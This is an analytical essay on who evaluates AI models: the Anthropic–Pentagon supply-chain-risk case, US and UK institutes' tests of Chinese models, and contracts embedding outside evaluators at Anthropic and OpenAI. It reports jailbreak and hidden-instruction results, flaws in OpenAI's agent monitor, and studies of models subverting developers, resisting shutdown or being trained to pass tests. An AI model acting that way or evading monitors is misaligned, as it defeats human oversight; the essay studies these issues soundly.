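Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the broader law limited it to suppliers with bad motives. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed because the law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, which a person can do without meaning harm. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it to refuse tasks, which can deny the Pentagon a function it wants. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of motive.

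This also let the majority say it did not dispute Lin's conclusions. The law in her case requires an "adversary", a word that suggests hostility. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

The two rulings also differed over procedure. Lin held that the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. The broader law normally requires this too, but lets the government delay that step when national security is urgent. The majority found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March.

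Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Republican presidents nominated all three judges, so party doesn't explain the split, but Trump nominated both judges in the majority.

The court had deferred to military judgement in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the majority wrote that the president and the secretary must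 balance the competing risks. Judges have good reasons to defer, since they know less than officials about military needs, but deference leaves the final judgement with the party that wants the product.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats. Former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other former security officials backed the request. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds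 Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

For now, Anthropic's victory in California gives it limited relief. The designation under the broader law remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

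### A safeguard to the seller, a risk to the buyer

A developer may consider a model safe because it refuses tasks that it can't do reliably or shouldn't do at all, while a commander may consider the same model dangerous because it might refuse a legitimate task when lives depend on it. Katsas called that risk a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

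This concern applies more to how Anthropic trains Claude than to the two limits that started the dispute. Training could make a model refuse a task its developer never anticipated, whereas a contract term can't make it stop working in the middle of a mission. The Pentagon could run its own tests for such refusals, but they wouldn't cover every situation in a war. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory update it.

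That reasoning could apply to any leading AI company, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, a "supply chain risk" is a product whose restrictions conflict with what the buyer considers necessary. Readers can learn little from the label about how likely the product is to cause an accident. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the safety question Anthropic had raised.

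The Pentagon cleared Claude for sensitive work while the two limits were in force, then called Anthropic a security risk after a public quarrel over the same limits. This reversal is a possible sign of bias. By then, officials had learned that Anthropic would not give way and that someone at the company had apparently questioned a real operation. The Pentagon was also planning to use Claude more widely, which made any refusal more serious. These facts could justify changing suppliers, but they don't explain why Hegseth considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, or why the government went on to discuss using Mythos for sensitive work. The simplest explanation is that officials used the label partly as leverage.

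Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own limits either. Amodei had campaigned publicly on AI safety, and a reputation for principle helps the company recruit. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures by then. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the appeal, although their employers could gain from its exclusion.

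Competition among suppliers also weakens any limit that one of them sets, because a military buyer can turn to another developer that accepts its terms, just as a developer can look for a lenient evaluator. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military with AI. In an internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the deal's safety measures "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just won the business.

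### Do national-security aims lower the standard?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argue that the damage goes beyond one contract. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) compares AI with older dangerous technologies such as nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a system stays within an accepted level of risk. Governments have not agreed on such levels for AI, so AI companies and safety organisations have set looser standards of their own. They justify these by pointing to speculative threats to human survival and to an arms race that must be won quickly to protect national security. Treating defeat in that race as the worst outcome makes ordinary failures seem tolerable and caution seem dangerous. Khlaaf and Myers West predict that armed forces will then adopt unreliable and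 insecure models, which will weaken national security.

Suppose a military system may have at most one dangerous failure per million hours of use, and testers run it for 1,000 hours without one. By a standard statistical rule, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of dangerous failures is below about 3 per 1,000 hours, which is 3,000 times the permitted level. A commander who rushes the system into use at that point has accepted a much weaker standard of proof, even if nobody has changed the written limit.

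The Pentagon's recent policy fits Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and he set a goal of putting new models into military use within 30 days of their public release. The memo and the cuts at the test office are good evidence that leaders were willing to accept more risk for speed, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to, because a real military threat can justify more risk. The argument also counts against Anthropic, since Khlaaf and Myers West don't think AI companies should decide how much risk the public bears.

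Defenders of military self-review can point out that commanders have a stronger reason to test honestly than most developers do, because unreliable weapons can kill their own side. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. But the military had cleared the Patriot despite this incentive, and the officials who approve a weapon are rarely the people who fly near it. The incentive is weaker still when the likely victims are foreign civilians, because the commander suffers little from their deaths or injuries.

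Armed forces also need secrecy, since a published list of a weapon's failures would help an enemy defeat it. This is a good reason to keep test results from the public, but not from inspectors who have security clearances and no part in buying the weapon. The Pentagon's test office was set up to carry out such inspections, so halving its staff weakens the case for secrecy.

### Other countries

Little comparable evidence is public elsewhere. The best-known account concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the system about 90% accurate and then approved its wide use. They also reported that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would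 mean about 3,700 mistakes. Israel's military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, the army chose its own test and decided during a war how many errors to accept, and most of the harm fell on people outside the army.

Britain has published more about its procedures for reviewing military AI than about the results. Military lawyers carry out its weapons reviews, and Ministry of Defence rules from November 2024 require each defence organisation to appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. In Britain, too, the buyer therefore judges its own purchases. The European Union's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and China and Russia reveal very little about how they approve their military AI.

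## Government institutes that rate domestic and foreign models

The United States and Britain each have a public institute that tests leading models from companies at home and abroad, including models the government isn't buying. The institutes earn nothing from AI sales, but they depend on developers for early access and on governments with industrial and security aims. A government that promotes its own AI industry may want its institute to rate domestic models leniently and foreign models harshly.

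### What the institutes are for

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose main job is to help business. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that national security had served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

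CAISI's new task list still included testing for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also included assessing "adversary" systems, guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and helping ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The administration has since given the institute a third name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks. These duties give the institute a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones, however honest its scientists are.

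Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the country's technology industry. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the government announced a partnership with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. The renamings of the British and American institutes both moved attention towards dangers that matter to security agencies, so neither institute is likely to give a model an adverse label for problems such as discriminating against job applicants.

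The American institute has had little protection from politics. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026).

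In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior staff would make the move, which a White House official attributed to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), citing two former officials, describes an informal arrangement for staff to report to a White House office. Supporters hope closer ties will bring the institute more money and influence. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Closer ties would also give people with a political stake in the results more control over the testers.

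AISI is close to political leaders too, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer treats this as a source of influence, which it may be, but it also makes AISI look less independent.

### Access by agreement

Both institutes get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, which lets testers measure abilities that refusals would otherwise hide.

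A developer that dislikes a rating can stop cooperating, so the institutes have a reason to be tactful about American companies. They have much less reason to be tactful about Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, because they can download and test those models without the companies' cooperation. The published ratings could therefore be harsher on Chinese models even if nobody at the institutes cared which country led in AI.

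Publication may widen this difference. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly published tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but CAISI's main public evaluations since its renaming have covered Chinese models. According to Transformer, in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Yet NIST (2026) released a report on a Chinese model on 17 July and another six days later. The ban may have ended quickly or had exceptions. If it applied only to American models, it would bias the public record even if every published result were accurate.

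The tester may also have little say in the government's decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model at issue before the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. Transformer reports that CAISI's findings had little influence and that the outcome depended on a struggle among people the president listens to.

### The DeepSeek report and its successors

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, using 19 public and private benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

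The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that CAISI had hidden in material they had to read. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

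CAISI concluded that these shortcomings "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Lutnick went further, saying the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The tests can't support that claim, because the only foreign models they covered came from one Chinese company.

CAISI's later reports were more restrained:

| Chinese model and date of report | Ability compared with American models | Safeguards or censorship | Results in its favour |
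|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English | Beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, by 93.1% to 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not covered | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Never refused to develop software exploits; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models | No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it |
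| Kimi K3, July 2026, with AISI | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models | Did not refuse to attempt hacking tasks | Completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts |

The way CAISI ran the models affects what its safeguard results show. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models in 2025 instead of using the company's online service. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) says that CAISI again used its own cloud servers, but tested the American models' safeguards through online services, with any extra filters the developers provide to the public. The assessment therefore compared an unfiltered Chinese model with filtered American products, and CAISI warned that results from Chinese companies' own services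 might differ.

The comparison is fair for businesses or criminals who download the model. It is weaker evidence about the safety of Z.ai's service, which may have its own filters.

### Did the comparison serve industrial policy?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls CAISI's September 2025 report "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objects that it contains no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft by DeepSeek. That is a fair objection to treating the report as proof of Chinese spying, but CAISI's main security finding was that outsiders could easily misuse or hijack the models, which can be true of a model with no backdoor. Hartford also has an interest in the reputation of open-weight models, because he builds and publishes them.

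CAISI said it wrote the report because Trump's AI Action Plan required it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. It also cited the models' rapid spread, noting that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Widespread use is a good reason to test a product. But the plan determined which country's models CAISI would examine and what it would look for, and the government that issued the plan wants American AI to dominate. For example, CAISI counted Chinese party narratives, but a neutral survey of propaganda would also count narratives that other governments favour.

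Several later findings are hard to explain as promotion of American industry, because a government that only wanted to discourage customers from using Chinese models would have left them out. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was more cost-efficient than American models of similar ability, which reversed a finding in the first report that had favored American models. It also said that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

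National interest can favor either a low or a high hacking score for a Chinese model. A low score supports the claim that American AI is ahead, but it also makes the Chinese model look less dangerous. Officials who want tougher restrictions on Chinese AI would benefit from a high score.

Other tests support the finding that DeepSeek's early models were easy to misuse, but they suggest that nationality isn't the main reason. In January 2025 the American company Cisco, which sells AI security products, tried 50 harmful prompts from a public benchmark on DeepSeek R1, and all of them worked. Its attacks also succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Cisco used different prompts from CAISI's study and mostly different models.

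### Do results depend on the evaluator's country?

CAISI checked that it had set up two Chinese models correctly by reproducing their developers' results. It matched DeepSeek's published result for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on that test and a mathematics one. The agreement makes it unlikely that CAISI crippled the models, but these tests have multiple-choice or numerical answers, which leave little room for judgement, whereas graders of safeguard tests have to decide whether a reply is really harmful.

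DeepSeek and CAISI disagreed about V4 Pro's overall ability because they used different tests. On DeepSeek's reported benchmarks, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics test, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. CAISI weighted mathematics, software and three other fields equally, and a different weighting would change the estimate of how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models.

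CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. This stops an evaluator from dropping tests that the foreign model passes, but the evaluator can still favour subjects in which domestic models are known to be strong. Keeping PortBench private prevents developers from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders cannot check the questions.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's report with the roughly constant one in an index from the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds a narrowing gap in hacking, with leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. These three trends cover different skills and models,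 so they may all be right.

In their most similar tests, CAISI and Britain's AISI used different sets of hacking tasks, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, although GLM-5.2 did worse on AISI's longer simulated attacks. Their agreement is reassuring about CAISI's competence but is weak evidence against national bias, because Britain is an American ally and the institutes work together.

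Chinese evaluations of American models would be a better test. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and American models and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines" for intolerable risk, so it didn't single out American models as unacceptable. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Chinese government is also building its own safety benchmark, which deals with problems such as data leaks and false answers.

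To isolate the effect of nationality, an American and a Chinese institute would both have to run the same tests on the same models from both countries. If the American institute scored the American model 80 and the Chinese model 60, while the Chinese institute scored them 75 and 65, each would have scored its own country's model higher than the other institute did. A difference in general strictness could not explain this, because it would shift both scores equally. The cause might be bias, or each institute might be better at getting good results from familiar models.

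### Scale AI as an outside evaluator

In February 2025, before it was renamed, the American institute agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that sold training data to leading AI developers. According to Scale AI, developers of any size could volunteer to have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute. The government would not have to pay to build its own testing facilities.

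Scale would have been grading its own customers, which makes it a second-party assessor even though it had a government partner. Developers could also have withheld bad results from the institute.

The conflict grew in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive. After that, any test by Scale, whether of Meta's models or a rival's, would have been run by a company partly owned by a major developer. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment relies mostly on tests from CAISI itself, universities and OpenAI. Its capability scores also draw on older results from Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale helped create, but other evaluators use that exam too, so its use here doesn't show that the arrangement continued.

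### What joint testing can correct

A second country can catch mistakes that the first one misses and publish results that the first would prefer to withhold. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the two institutes' shared finding that the Chinese model never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The institutes tested the model before its weights were public, and the way it was hosted limited which tests they could run.

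The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science develops common methods. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the network's guidance, says evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria but may need different prompts to bring out each model's best performance. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

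The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards or how to interpret results, so two countries could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe. The members also share tools. For example, CAISI uses AISI's testing software, Inspect. A fault in a shared tool could skew every member's results.

Averaging results from several countries reduces their independent errors but not a bias they share. Suppose two institutes' scores each vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and both institutes also mark Chinese models 5 points too low. Averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation to about 2.8 points, but Chinese models' scores are still 5 points too low on average. A Chinese partner would be a better check than another American ally, because its bias would probably favor Chinese models. But each government would have to let a rival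 study its most advanced models before release, including what they can do in a cyberattack.

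## Contracts that let outside evaluators into AI companies

Government institutes and private evaluators can test unreleased models only if developers let them. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access to its systems, records or staff. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since signed contracts with outside organisations. The terms matter because even an evaluator with no stake in a model's sales can't give the public a reliable verdict if the company picks the evidence and edits the report.

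### What the evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR and the non-profit Transluce, has a written standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes its main clauses, which bar the developer from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator and require the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest, using a checklist as a guide. METR completed the checklist for its report on rogue deployments at four AI companies.

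The forum asked for more in an open letter on 18 September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists conditions that more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, want every leading AI company to accept:

- No such company should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it or make its reward depend on what it finds.
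- The evaluator should have full control over its report and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- It should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.
- The company should have a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
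- The company should not retaliate, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator should have funding that continues even if its findings are unflattering.

A flat fee from the developer would satisfy the payment condition, although the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favoured their own side even when paid one. The exception for intellectual property is also wide, since a company can describe almost any detail of how it trains a model as intellectual property. The signatories have interests of their own. Several run organisations that could do the embedded work, and the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which later signed an agreement with OpenAI.

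### The summer pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had already tried a more restrictive arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors the company's AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They worked under escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found flaws. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this.

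OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the visit ended. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of a monitoring system's weaknesses would help people evade it. But OpenAI could redact the evaluators' work, and unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose what had been removed. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI removed nothing or removed the worst finding. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

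### The autumn agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. On 14 October METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish promptly, and that any redactions or limits on access be disclosed. Anthropic, which had become more flexible in the negotiations, announced its agreement with METR the next day.

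On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms and OpenAI's descriptions of all four projects. The terms for METR and Goodfire are less clear.

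| Agreement | Staff, length and payment | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report | How the evaluator can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; METR takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto over findings | It can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the contents |
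| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; payment unclear | Code, data and models relevant to four agreed claims; only employees OpenAI has authorised | Confidential information, and statements by employees that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently | It can explain how redactions and refusals limited its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments; METR takes no payment | In the first, model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information | Unclear |
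| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; OpenAI must approve the staff; no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety documents | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | It can appeal to executives and the board's safety committee, and publish which requests OpenAI refused |
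| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models during training | Confidential information | Unclear |

These terms improve on the summer pilot because Apollo and Transluce can at least tell readers when OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Nobody can yet judge how well the terms work in practice, because Transluce's staff were due to start only in early December and Apollo didn't announce a starting date.

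### How close the access comes to the promise

Anthropic's agreement comes closest to what Amodei and Altman promised. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, it withholds model architecture and legally privileged material, and the forum's letter made no exception for either.

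Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The embedded team must also keep its work from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but presumably leaves fewer people at METR able to check the team's reasoning.

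Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that a team this small will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's documents and will leave some unread. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the agreement the best news he had seen all week, since companies rarely volunteer for such scrutiny. Both views are reasonable, because six people with good access can find a serious problem but can't establish that there are no others.

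OpenAI's agreements give outside assessors much less access than employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation.

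Apollo can suggest which employees to interview, but OpenAI decides. Suppose five of 200 employees know about a problem and Apollo can talk to 20. If Apollo chose the 20 at random, it would have about a 41% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If OpenAI chooses them, the chance could be higher, because the company knows who works on what, or it could be zero. Employees may also say nothing because management has to be given their names first, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom attributed their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators.

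Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. An advantage of this narrow scope is that the claims are specific enough that Apollo could disprove them. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods, so it may be unable to follow up a problem it notices elsewhere. OpenAI may also withhold information because sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or harmful to its intellectual property, though it has promised not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

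Apollo wants employee-level access so that it can do its job even if a developer tries to hide something. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites an example from John Steidley of another evaluator, Palisade Research. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown only because its developer trained it to pass. An outsider could detect this with the training data, but not from the model's answers alone. The pilot gives Apollo only training data relevant to the four claims.

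OpenAI has defended these limits by pointing to the lack of standards. It is right that the industry has not settled on one. AEF-1 and the forum's letter existed before the agreements, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its conditions, but both are voluntary, and the letter's signatories wrote that far more work was necessary. The lack of a settled standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on AI safety, and left out Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the agreements, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign.

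In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group that belongs to the forum, warns that a poorly constructed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For instance, a company could cite the presence of evaluators as evidence of safety even if the evaluators had seen very little.

### What the evaluators may publish

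Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings but hasn't offered every evaluator the same freedom. It is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the third. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

Anthropic initially said that SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August risk report, was in the first tier. It later removed this from its announcement, and Reuters corrected its story (Soni, *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès*). It is unclear whether SecureBio needs permission to publish. If it does, a favourable review would carry less weight, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

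Apollo accepted an unusual restriction on publishing what it learns from OpenAI employees. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the most candid evidence. Apollo may still reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. That would make a refusal look suspicious, so OpenAI has a reason not to refuse too often.

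The most damaging restriction may be the one on internal-only models, which a company uses itself but hasn't released. Transluce will have access to at least one of them but can't publish results about it. Suppose Transluce had studied GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI withdrew because of poor alignment results. These terms would have kept Astra out of the public report, so readers would have seen results only for models that OpenAI had judged fit to release. The public record would have made OpenAI's models look better than they were, even if neither Transluce nor OpenAI had said anything false.

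Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. This is a safeguard because the committee can halt a release. But its members will be the only outsiders to see the complete report, and they answer to a part-owner of OpenAI.

METR's November report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows how redaction can work under a fairly open agreement. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, says the project began well before the embedding agreement and is separate from it. METR was free to publish its estimate of a twofold speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but called that estimate very uncertain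 too.

METR acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions make the public rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and wasn't confident.

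The redactions make it equally hard to show that METR was too alarmed or not alarmed enough. METR's researchers disagreed with each other on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so other experts with the same evidence might have given a different estimate.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's statement accepting that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them on safety as well as commercial grounds, since helping other developers go faster would increase the danger METR was worried about. When secrecy serves both safety and sales, readers can't tell from a redaction which mattered more to the company. METR's right to dispute redactions under the newer agreement should help, because METR will have read the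 redacted passages.

### The evaluators' own ties

Access and publication rights address the company's control over an evaluation, but evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the 2025 paper on industry influence over technology research, thinks AEF-1 handles these conflicts badly. Its checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor, but not staff who left such a job last month, consulted for one of these companies in the past or are considering a job offer from one. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

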